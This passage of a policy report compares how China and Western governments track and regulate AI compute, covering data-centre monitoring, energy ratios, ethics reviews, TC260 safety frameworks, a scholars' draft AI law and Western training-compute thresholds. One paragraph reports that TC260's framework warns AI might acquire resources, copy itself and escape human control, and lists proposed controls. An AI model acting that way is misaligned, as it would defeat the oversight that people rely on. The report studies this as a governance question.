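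Doubts about the official totals are separate from doubts about coverage. In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared MIIT's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The version printed in The Star, *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), puts the official figure at more than 6,000 times the Chinese compute on that list. Much of this gap comes from precision. At the 64-bit precision the Top500 uses, the official total would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the article's estimate.

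A gap of several hundredfold remains between MIIT's total and the Top500 figure, but the Top500 is a voluntary list, it was never a count of AI data centres, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines to it. The gap is therefore poor evidence that China has a hidden reserve or that MIIT invented its number. A more serious weakness of MIIT's total is that it depends on what operators report, and nobody outside the government can check their entries.

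### What officials can see

TC609's standard for monitoring interfaces was still in development in the spring of 2026. Wang and Wu mention data on the distribution, workload and utilisation of compute on the Shenzhen platform. Xiamen's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is much more exact. It specifies how data centres should send daily reports to the municipal scheduling platform, down to the name of each field.

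| Subject | What a centre in Xiamen reports |
|---|---|
| Chips | Identity number, server, brand, model and speed of every AI chip |
| Customers | Company name, official registration code and industry |
| Use | Each customer's compute per day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Load | Each customer's use of chips, memory, storage and network, hour by hour |
| Sales | Compute sold and unsold, number of customers, new customers this month |

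City officials can therefore learn not only capacity, location and occupancy, but also which company rented how much compute, on whose chips, and how heavily it used them at a given hour. The daily reports do not identify models or training runs. Centres also submit information on their contracts, for which the city has a list of codes for application scenarios, so officials may learn the general purpose of a rental.

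Officials could infer more than the forms ask for. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 PFLOPS, about the capacity of 1,000 H100s, and the chips run at 85 per cent utilisation for 60 days. Multiplying speed, time and utilisation gives about 4.4 × 10^24 operations. This is an upper limit, because a chip can be busy all day and still fall well short of its nominal speed. A steady load for two months, with heavy traffic between the machines, would look like training, whereas the load from answering users' questions tends to rise and fall with the time of day. Officials still could not be certain, because the customer might be running fifty small experiments at once.

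The forms also introduce errors. When a chip's speed is given as a range, Xiamen tells centres to report the highest figure. "Use" means the share of compute rented out in the centre-wide figures, even if the customer leaves the chips idle, but it means actual load in the hourly figures for each customer.

Xiamen's rules apply to one city, and there is no evidence that the Shenzhen platform receives the same detail. An April 2026 draft standard for monitoring platforms, by a Guangxi federation of e-commerce companies, would also collect the type, priority and running time of each job. The draft carries little weight because it is a trade association's working document, and its English title, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", was apparently left over from another document. It still suggests that recording jobs as well as machines is technically routine.

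MIIT's China Computing Power Platform will be broader. 王世玉 and 孙蓟潍 (2026), of China's state television, report that the ministry wants regions and companies to use the platform's data to adjust what they build and match supply to demand. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, the Chinese platforms provide visibility mainly to support allocation.

### One training run in three data centres

A developer that cannot find enough chips in one centre might spread a single training run across several. Renting 10,000 H100-class chips in each of three centres would give it 30 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. At 30 per cent of full speed, a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, would take about 129 days.

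Running one job across distant centres is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results. CAICT describes a trial in which China Telecom and Huawei reduced the delay to 1.1 milliseconds over roughly 100 kilometres. Light in optical fibre takes about one millisecond to make a 100-kilometre round trip, so the delay at that distance can't fall much further. Between centres 1,500 kilometres apart, the round trip would take at least 15 milliseconds. Huanqiu reports that the average user of the National Supercomputing Internet draws on about three centres at once, but that does not mean one job runs across all three.

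How the developer rents the machines determines what the authorities would learn. If it goes through an interconnection node, the request, the identifiers of the three clusters and the scheduling data should reach the national node. An official could then see that one customer had taken 30,000 chips in three places. The developer could instead deal with each supplier directly. Fang Lei, an executive at the compute supplier Jiuzhang, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that model companies can combine his chips with another provider's over fast dedicated lines. He thinks the customer should do the scheduling because it cares most about the cost.

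If a developer splits a run across three centres, each centre knows only its own share. If all three reported in Xiamen's format, an official could match the customer's registration code and add up the parts. But a developer that signed the contracts through three subsidiaries would look like three customers, and if one centre was outside the monitoring systems, its third of the run would be missing. The daily forms would not link the three rentals to a single model in any of these cases.

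The size of the run would not trigger a review either. Neither the 2025 plan nor the construction plan for the nodes sets a compute threshold above which developers must notify anyone or wait for approval. MIIT is promoting runs of this kind, and the 2025 plan calls for training across mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips to support models with up to ten trillion parameters. The plan's security measures protect networks and data.

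上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice from Shanghai's industry authority, includes compute facilities of 800 standard racks or more in that year's energy inspections. Inspectors check whether a centre exceeds its energy limits, regardless of what its customers are running. Separate Chinese rules on AI services may apply to a model once a company offers it to the public.

### Compared with a register of large clusters

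Western proposals for registers, such as the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss, are meant to reveal who is building powerful AI. The revoked American rule on reporting large clusters applied whether or not the owners rented them out. Xiamen's platform records every chip in a participating centre, however small, but a large private cluster can stay off it. The American rule's scope was therefore better for finding an unusually powerful system. However, its cluster threshold counted only machines in a single data centre, so it would have missed the three linked centres. The separate duty to report training runs could have caught them.

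The Star notes that the American government publishes no single national figure for AI compute, because private companies own most of the machines and measure them by different standards. Anyone who wants a total must rely on estimates such as Epoch AI's. China publishes a total every quarter, but not the list of sites and owners behind it, so foreign governments would still need some form of inspection to check the total.

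## Data centre rules: compute as a load on power, land and water

China's most concrete requirements for computing facilities concern where companies may build them and how much electricity they may waste, whereas companies that join its registers and scheduling platforms mostly have to give the state information. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025, about 30 per cent more than a year earlier and 1.6 per cent of national consumption, according to the financial news outlet 券商中国 (2026). The outlet gives a forecast of 6 per cent for that share in 2030, while Dagong, a Chinese credit-rating agency, cites one of 5.3 per cent.

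### Three ratios

In the glossary of the 2023 Action Plan, MIIT and its partners define three measures, normally averaged over a year:

power usage effectiveness (PUE) = total electricity ÷ electricity used by IT equipment

water usage effectiveness (WUE) = litres of water ÷ kWh used by IT equipment

carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) = kilograms of CO2 ÷ kWh used by IT equipment

Suppose the servers, storage and network equipment in a data centre use 100 million kWh in a year, and cooling, power conversion and lighting use another 30 million. Its PUE is 130 ÷ 100 = 1.3. If it consumes 150 million litres of water, its WUE is 1.5 litres per kWh. If its electricity causes an illustrative 0.6 kg of CO2 per kWh, its CUE is 0.78. Buying 80 per cent of its power from wind and solar farms would cut the CUE to about 0.16 but leave the PUE at 1.3.

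All three formulas divide by the electricity that goes into the IT equipment. If the owner installs new chips that calculate twice as fast on the same power, none of the ratios changes. The glossary includes one measure that accounts for computing performance, a server's lifetime carbon emissions per unit of performance, but the ministries set no limit for it.

### Requirements and their force

Most of the numbers in the table come from a special action plan for green and low-carbon data centres, which the NDRC, MIIT, the National Energy Administration and the National Data Administration issued in July 2024. The table also includes one rule from 2023 and one from the State Council's carbon-peak plan of July 2026, which Yicai (2026) reported.

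| Requirement | Year | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Extra justification for new projects where less than half the rack space is in use | 2023 | Instruction to local governments, no penalty |
| "In principle" no new clusters or large centres in a city whose existing centres are less than half full | 2024 | Instruction to planners, with room for exceptions |
| Rack use of at least 60 per cent by the end of 2025 | 2024 | National target |
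| Average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025 | 2024 | National target |
| PUE within 1.25 for new and expanded large centres by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Standard for approving projects |
| PUE no higher than 1.2 for projects in the hub nodes | 2024 | Worded as a prohibition |
| More than 80 per cent green power at new hub centres by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Target, which reviewers consider when approving projects |
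| New facilities to run mainly on non-fossil power | 2026 | Policy direction without a percentage |

The plan has no numerical ceiling for water, although it calls for stricter water assessments.

Plans like these bind officials and affect companies mainly through the energy review, which a large project must pass before construction starts. The four agencies told reviewers to be strict and to examine each project's plan for renewable power, so a PUE ceiling can stop a data centre at the design stage. For centres already running, the general legal limit is a PUE of 1.5, the lowest passing grade in the mandatory national standard GB 40879. The agencies also promised to study higher electricity prices for inefficient centres.

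As an exception for AI, local governments are to speed up the energy review of AI computing centres that belong to the national AI programme and make sure these centres get the power they need.

The green-power target became stricter over time. In early 2025 several agencies called for new hub data centres to use more than 80 per cent green power. A National Data Administration official quoted by Huanqiu listed the December 2023 Opinions on the national network first among the policies behind this. Dagong notes that the wording has since changed from "strive for" to "ensure".

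But a data centre's "green" power does not always come directly from a wind farm. Wang Hongzhi, who heads the energy administration, puts green power at nearly 40 per cent of the electricity used in China. A centre on the ordinary grid therefore has to reach 80 per cent by trading, including through green certificates, which prove that someone generated renewable electricity somewhere. In the DigiChina forum, Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, says he expects clean electricity to cover China's new demand under the current five-year plan but to displace little coal. In that case, an 80 per cent share at new data centres would slow the growth of emissions without reducing them.

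### Planning compute and electricity together

China's grid cannot always absorb all the wind and solar power available. Dagong reports that the share of available wind power used fell from 95.9 per cent in 2024 to 94.3 per cent in 2025, and the share of available solar power used fell from 96.8 to 94.8 per cent. A data centre next to a wind farm can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. Chinese officials call the joint planning of data centres and power supply "compute-power coordination" (算电协同).

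*Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), issued by the NDRC and the energy administration in September 2025, is mostly about using AI to run power stations and grids, but its goals include powering compute in an economical and environmentally friendly way by 2030. In April 2026 the same two bodies, with MIIT and the data administration, addressed the power supply for AI in the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). According to China Energy News (2026), planners are to treat a project's share of green power as an important factor in choosing its site, and to explore direct supply from nuclear plants and hydrogen. The agencies also want pilots that pair AI facilities of a gigawatt or more with their own energy systems. With a PUE of 1.2 and about a kilowatt per chip, one gigawatt would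 supply some 830,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class.

They also want data centres to change when they use power. Wang says urgent tasks should get a guaranteed supply and those that can wait should move to hours that suit the grid. In Qinghai, a scheduling platform already lets computing centres shift their power use to hours when green power peaks. *The AI+ energy action plan*, from the newsletter chinapolicy, says data centre operators want power that is reliable, clean and cheap, but no grid can offer all three at once. In the newsletter's interpretation, Beijing is asking each centre to choose among these and pay for its choice.

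Yang Bao told the China Securities Journal (2026) that most computing clusters still draw a constant load and that the arrangements for paying them to adjust it are incomplete. An industry veteran told the same newspaper that most companies want to take part but are afraid to invest heavily because nobody has settled how to divide the profits.

### How a target reaches a city

Chongqing, half of the Chengdu-Chongqing hub, published its own plan for an energy and computing hub on 15 June 2026. Its annex gives annual figures for the national aims.

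| Chongqing | 2025 (result) | 2026 (target) | 2027 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE of new data centres | 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Green power at new data centres | no figure | 80% | 80% |
| Intelligent compute the city can schedule (EFLOPS) | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The city names the offices responsible for each task. Four offices, including the data bureau and the energy bureau, share responsibility for green power and efficiency. The plan requires them to "ensure" that the green share exceeds 80 per cent, which fits Dagong's observation about the wording.

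The annex also shows a missed target. The 2024 plan capped PUE at 1.2 for projects in hub nodes, but Chongqing's new centres had a PUE of 1.3 in 2025, and the city now aims to reach 1.2 by 2027. The comparison is not exact, because the city's figure may include small centres and others outside the designated cluster. There is no sign that officials were penalised for missing the ceiling.

Chongqing's compute is meant to more than triple over the same two years. With the same chips, lowering the PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 would save about 8 per cent of the electricity per calculation. The efficiency target therefore does very little to limit the city's total electricity demand, although some of the new capacity will be in Xinjiang, which is to supply Chongqing with both compute and power.

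The occupancy target seems to have been easier to meet nationally. The ministry put rack use at 71.4 per cent in June 2026, well above the 60 per cent due by the end of 2025, though some cities may still have half-empty data centres. There is no comparable national figure for green power at new hub centres.

Inspections are detailed, but their consequences are mild. MIIT's inspection handbook (2024) covers large data centres and suggests adding others that use at least 10 million kWh a year. The operator reports first, then inspectors check the meters and calculate the PUE from a full year of readings. If they find unreasonable energy use, they send the company a letter suggesting improvements. Under its 2024–2027 plan for existing data centres, the city of Beijing monitors centres with a PUE above 1.35 more closely and pays up to 1,200 yuan per tonne of coal equivalent saved by a retrofit.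 An owner can receive either this payment or support for converting the building into an AI computing centre, but not both.

### Reporting in Europe, permits in America

Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report every year to a European database on indicators including energy and water use, PUE, reuse of waste heat and the share of renewable energy. This duty binds companies by law, which the Chinese plans do not do directly, but it sets no PUE ceiling. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, goes further and requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2, the same number as in China's hubs.

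The United States has no federal PUE ceiling for private data centres. President Trump's July 2025 order on permits covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of load or cost at least $500 million. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews for these projects, and also covers the gas, coal and nuclear plants that supply them. The order revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that tied the use of federal sites to new clean power.

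A 100-megawatt data centre with a PUE of 1.2 would power about 83,000 H100-class chips, close to the roughly 100,000 at which Executive Order 14110 once required a report. Data centres of about that size now qualify for help with permits.

The Chinese fast track for priority AI centres has much the same purpose, though officials still expect those centres to use green power. Some American states also have requirements similar to China's. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency.

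### Is energy a common measure?

Energy is a better candidate than most for a measure shared by Chinese and Western rules. Chinese, European and American engineers calculate power usage effectiveness (PUE) with the same formula, which the Green Grid, an American-led industry group, popularised in the 2000s. China and the EU both collect annual figures for individual buildings, including quite small ones. A building that uses ten million kWh a year has a steady load of about 1.1 megawatts, equivalent to roughly a thousand AI chips, or a hundredth of the number covered by the American cluster rule.

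A large load is also hard to hide, because somebody has to build the connection. In Shaoguan, the cluster of the Greater Bay Area hub, the Guangdong grid company spent more than 650 million yuan on three substations for 22 computing projects, according to 王, 许 and 刘 (2026). It built them alongside the data centres, so it knew the planned demand before the chips arrived. (How far power draw could help to check a treaty is a matter for a later section.)

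A cupboard of servers and a gigawatt campus can have the same PUE, so the ratio does not measure an amount of compute. Estimating compute from the IT electricity in the denominator requires knowing which chips are used. Suppose the data centre in the first example, with its 100 million kWh of IT electricity, contained only H100-class chips drawing a kilowatt each. They would run for 100 million chip-hours and perform at most 3.6 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, more than the reporting threshold for models in Executive Order 14110. The maximum would be 7.2 × 10^26 with chips twice as efficient, and a small fraction of either figure with ordinary processors.

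The conversion works even less well for a whole country. China's intelligent compute at the end of 2025, equal to about 1.6 million H100s, would use some 14 billion kWh in a year at full load, or 21 billion with a PUE of 1.5. That is an eighth of the 170 billion kWh attributed to computing facilities. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, but even if that doubled the figure, most of the electricity went to other machines. The national totals are uncertain too. Growth of 30 per cent in 2025 implies about 131 billion kWh for 2024, but CAICT counted 150 billion for data centres in 2023, so the two totals must cover different things.

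Chinese inspectors ask what a data centre is used for. The form in MIIT's handbook has a line for the type of work, with AI training and AI inference among the examples, and another for the share of servers with GPUs. An energy inspector could therefore pick out large training sites, which could not be identified from the EU's energy indicators alone. But the operator fills in the answer, and the PUE limits are the same for a training cluster as for a bank's servers.

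None of these PUE ceilings restricts how much a company may compute, and meeting them can make room for more computing. Lowering the PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 leaves 25 per cent more power for chips on the same grid connection. A clause in the 2024 plan comes closest to capping quantity. It encourages local governments to approve new data centres only if energy use at old ones falls by at least as much, which limits electricity use but not compute. By the conversion in the 2023 Action Plan, 1 EFLOPS takes 500,000 ordinary server processors, which would draw 100 megawatts at an assumed 200 watts each. H100-class chips provide the same capacity at 16 bits with about one megawatt. Even allowing for the difference in precision, a city that replaced old servers with AI chips could multiply its compute at least fiftyfold without using any more power.

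## Compute in China's AI ethics, safety and draft AI law texts

Chinese regulators supervise AI systems through different texts from those that govern data centres. They cover ethics, safety and online content, and the duties in them mostly depend on what a system does and whom it reaches. Many mention compute, usually as something the state should supply or protect. Two texts from 2024 also suggest extra duties for AI above some level of compute, but neither is binding and neither specifies that level.

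### Compute to share and secure

In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Under the norms, anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI should respect human well-being, fairness, privacy and human control. The norms do not mention compute.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023, bind companies directly, but Article 6 imposes no duties concerning compute. It promotes the sharing of compute to make fuller use of existing capacity, and encourages companies to use "secure and trustworthy" chips, software and compute. A later section covers the push for domestic chips.

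The 2023 measures apply only to developers who offer their models to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore complete the largest training run in the country and have no duties under the measures until it launched a product. A company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. According to China Briefing (2026), the CAC had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, and added 48 services in March 2026.

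In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to support AI research, build infrastructure such as training data and compute, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. Compute appears among the support measures, and the article does not tie risk monitoring to it. The Legal 500's guide *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says the article sets no detailed duties for companies but expects it to serve as a legal basis for later AI rules.

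GB/T 45958-2025, a recommended national standard from 2025, is entirely about compute. It sets out a security framework for AI computing platforms, the hardware and system software on which developers train and run models. The framework aims to protect the platform, and the models and data on it, from attack. It does not regulate how powerful a model the platform can train.

### What triggers an ethics review

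MIIT and nine other bodies adopted trial measures on the ethics review of AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published them in early April. The measures cover research and development as well as finished services, and require approval before a project starts. This makes them the most obvious place in Chinese regulation to ask developers how large a planned training run will be.

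*China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the final text of the rules. They require a review when an AI project may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The project's leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, funding, testing methods, expected users and possible risks, but the list of required documents does not include an estimate of compute.

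The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. It reviews approved projects again at least once a year and can suspend or stop them if the risks change.

Some projects then need a second review by experts whom a ministry or provincial government brings together. The annex to the measures lists three kinds:

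- development of systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- development of algorithms, applications and systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

Neither the measures nor the annex uses compute or model size as a criterion. The August 2025 draft had the same procedure, and its rules on applications and review did not mention compute, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026)). Among other changes between the two versions, the agencies added privacy to the matters under review and removed from the application an explicit request to assess misuse and abuse.

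SESEC, a European standards project, calls the list a procedural trigger in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). The EU's AI Act sorts systems into formal classes, each with its own duties, whereas projects on the Chinese list face one more review and closer follow-up, generally every six months. Projects can skip the expert review if they already fall under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media and those rules make ethics a condition of approval. Large public chatbots will probably use this exemption.

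A review could still consider compute indirectly. The environment is among the possible grounds for a review, so a committee might ask how much electricity a very large run would use. MIIT and the science ministry can also change the list as needed. They could add training runs above a certain size without a new law, but so far they have listed types of system instead.

### Two versions of a safety framework

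TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, analyse version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). They argue that the framework matters, though neither version is binding, because standards bodies act on it quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. The CAC guided the work, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei took part.

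Version 1.0 treats compute as something to protect, and "computing facilities" are among the things its technical safeguards cover in the official English text (SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2025). It also treats compute as a burden on society, because data centres use so much electricity. In the governance chapter, the committee recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protections at every stage from design to maintenance.

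This recommendation comes closer to a compute threshold than anything else in the Chinese official documents discussed here. It specifies neither a number nor an agency to keep the register. It is also unclear whether "computing capacity" means the operations used to train a system or the speed of the machines that run it.

Version 2.0 develops the idea of compute as a burden, warning that "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" is speeding up the use of electricity, land and water, and making it harder to balance resources and pursue low-carbon growth, China Daily reports. The committee places this among AI's effects on society. Its concern is waste and bad planning, as in the rules on half-empty data centres and PUE. Building the same capacity in an orderly way, in the hubs and with green power, would address most of this concern.

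In the same document, the committee also warns that AI might in future make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and seek to escape human control. The newspaper's account does not specify which resources. Compute would be an obvious one, since a program that copies itself needs machines to run on, and Western researchers who worry about loss of control often make the same point. The framework addresses this risk through controls on the AI system itself. Sheehan and Singer mention circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a principle that humans should keep the final decision.

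Sheehan and Singer think the warnings about extreme risks are more than diplomacy. The framework came out during a domestic cybersecurity week and has mostly driven domestic standards, although TC260 also published an English version and the text refers to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They still judge that Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that political control of content remains the main motive for binding rules. Both points help explain why compute thresholds have not caught on, the second because the amount of compute behind a chatbot is almost no guide to whether it will give politically unacceptable answers.

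#### How the framework grades risk

Version 2.0 also introduced a method for grading risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system that advises doctors in thousands of hospitals would presumably rank above the same system in a university laboratory, even though both took the same compute to train.

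"Level of intelligence" is the factor closest to what a compute threshold is meant to measure. Regulators can assess it by testing a model, but only once the model is finished or nearly finished, and Sheehan and Singer describe the science of such tests as immature in China and elsewhere. Compute is easier to estimate before training begins, though it is a cruder guide to ability. TC260 could one day use compute as a first filter when assessing this factor.

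On 15 July 2026 the committee released a draft method for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. As China Briefing describes it, developers and operators would first classify an application by its scenario, its task (such as generating content or controlling a machine), and its capability and autonomy. They would then grade it on a five-level scale by the likelihood and severity of harm. Where the criteria point to different levels, the strictest one applies. The risks in the appendix range from attacks on computer systems to physical harm and effects on how people think. China Briefing's summary includes no compute criterion, and because the standard covers applications, it would be hard to apply to a trained model that has no application yet.

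### The scholars' draft law

A group of Chinese law professors and an engineer from CAICT published a complete draft AI law in March 2024, which has no official force. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 96 articles on subjects ranging from copyright to self-driving cars, and it uses "compute" in both of the senses compared here.

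Most of the draft law's provisions on compute treat it as infrastructure. Under Article 10, the state would build AI infrastructure, guide the allocation of compute and connect different kinds of it. Article 12 would require governments to follow national plans and protect the environment when they build facilities. Article 15 adds technical standards, regular inspections and secure hardware. Article 16 describes a national network much like the one the ministries are building, with planned nodes, trading in compute and public platforms that small companies can afford. Such a law would give existing policy a firmer legal basis without changing it much.

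Article 16 also lets a provincial or national authority appoint another operator as trustee of a compute facility, or have it take over, if "significant risks" arise in running the facility or its operator can no longer run it. For example, if a data centre in Gansu went bankrupt while hospitals and start-ups depended on it, the province could bring in a state telecoms company to keep it running. The stated purpose is stable operation, whereas Sastry and colleagues discuss control over compute partly as a way to stop dangerous work. The draft does not define "significant risks", so an official might try to use the power on a facility used for a dangerous model, but it is poorly suited to shutting a facility down because it is meant to keep facilities running.

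Article 65, on investigations, contains a better tool for that purpose. With approval from the head of their department, officials could seize equipment if there is evidence that someone used it for illegal AI activities. They could therefore take any number of chips from a developer who broke the law.

#### Critical AI

The drafters propose special duties for "critical AI". Under Article 50, this category includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general models on which others can build) that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use".

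The drafters therefore make a level of compute one of the criteria but leave the number to the authorities, who would write the grading standards and revise them as technology changes. The wording suggests that a model must be large in all three respects, although a regulator could read it more loosely. On the strict reading, a very large model with few users would not count. The drafters also do not specify whether "compute" means the total used in training.

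The procedure also differs from the American reporting rule. Under Executive Order 14110, a developer had to report once its training run was large enough. In the scholars' draft, the authorities identify critical AI and notify the provider, who then has seven working days to register. Without another source of information, such as the monitoring platforms, officials could easily miss a large unreleased model.

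Developers and providers of critical AI would have to:

- set up a security management unit and name a person responsible for protection
- assess the risks at least once a year and report to the authorities
- disclose risks to users and prepare an emergency plan
- report mergers, splits and closures

If critical AI caused harm, its provider would be liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault. For ordinary AI, liability would depend on a failure to meet the duties in the law. Serious violations could bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

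Article 95 would exempt scientific research on AI and free and open-source AI from the law, which would weaken the compute criterion considerably. Chinese developers have released many of their strongest models with open weights, so anyone can download them. If the authorities counted those models as open source, much of what the criterion was meant to cover would fall outside the law. Framework 2.0, by contrast, warns that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

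The table applies the criteria to three invented projects.

| Project | Filing under the 2023 measures | Expert ethics review, 2026 | "Critical AI" in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, for the company's own engineers only | No | Probably not | Doubtful, because few people use it |
| Small model that writes political posts in a public app | Yes | Yes, unless exempt through filing | Probably not |
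| Chatbot with 100 million users that took 10^25 operations to train | Yes | Yes, unless exempt through filing | Probably |

All three projects might need an ordinary ethics review. Apart from that, the project that used the most compute has the lightest duties, although it is the only one whose size would have made it reportable under the American order.

### Had China considered a compute threshold?

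In a September 2024 article on American and European compute thresholds, the Associated Press mentioned that China had also looked at measuring compute to decide which AI systems need safeguards. The most likely source is the scholars' draft, which had been public since March and which CSET had translated into English in May. Framework 1.0 is less likely because it appeared on 9 September, a few days after the article.

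The statement was accurate, but its reference to "China" can easily suggest that the government was close to adopting a rule. Chinese experts had proposed such a criterion, and within days an official committee recommended something similar. The experts had no authority to make rules, however, and the committee's framework was voluntary. The binding ethics measures of 2026 and the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law contain no threshold.

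Another group of scholars, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has continued to work on a model law first released in August 2023. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) proposes licences for activities on a "negative list" drawn up by the authorities and registration for others. Its summary also highlights protection for whistleblowers, tax incentives for small companies and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, but it does not highlight a compute threshold. A negative list could include one, but the authorities could also list medical uses or weapons research without measuring any computation.

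One of the contributors is Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. He also wrote an explanation of Framework 2.0 that singled out extreme risks, including uncontrollable AI, as one of its most important additions. Some of the people drafting Chinese AI law are therefore concerned about such risks. They have mainly turned to testing, licensing and human control, and less often to counting computing operations.

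### Where legislation stands

China has no comprehensive AI law, and the government has not published an official draft. China Briefing reports that China took a comprehensive law off its 2025 legislative agenda and chose to proceed through pilots, standards and narrower rules. The Legal 500 notes that the National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. These accounts can both be true, since a legislature can plan AI legislation without promising a comprehensive law.

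In June 2025 a group of congress members proposed an AI law with risk classes, ethics assessments and legal duties at each stage of an AI system's life, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Such proposals show interest in a law but do not commit the government to drafting one.

For now, technical standards fill much of the role that an AI law might have had. Most are voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether companies have complied with binding laws. A TC260 standard could therefore give a compute criterion practical force long before any AI law passes. The committee is taking comments on its draft grading standard until 13 September 2027.

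## Western compute thresholds: compute as a sign of risk

The scholars' draft law and the first TC260 framework suggested extra duties above some level of compute but did not specify the level. American and European lawmakers have specified numerical thresholds. Most are based on the number of operations used to train a single model, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must, for example, test it or publish a safety plan.

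A threshold of this kind is a filter. Travellers who bring €10,000 or more in cash into the EU must declare it, which gives customs officers a manageable number of people to question without implying that they are criminals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, similarly argue that crossing a compute threshold should lead to closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, and that the results should help to decide what precautions the developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article that Heim co-wrote, call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

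### The numbers and their duties

| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations (10^23 if the training data is mainly biological) | Report training plans, security measures and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Report location and capacity | Revoked with the rest of the order |
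| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Guidance since July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
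| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule for the reports that Executive Order 14110 required, but President Trump revoked the order before the bureau finalized the rule.

The order's cluster rule used the same kind of unit as Chinese plans. Its threshold of 10^20 operations per second is 100 EFLOPS, the same as Chongqing's target for 2027. Neither the order nor China's 2023 Action Plan specified a numerical precision. The surviving model thresholds count total operations, so they use a different unit from Chinese capacity figures.

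#### The European Union

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to persuade it that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

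The count covers all compute the developer uses to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating synthetic training data.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added two lower thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The American order used the same number as a sign of danger in biological models, whereas the EU uses it as a sign that a model has many uses. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25.

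#### The American states

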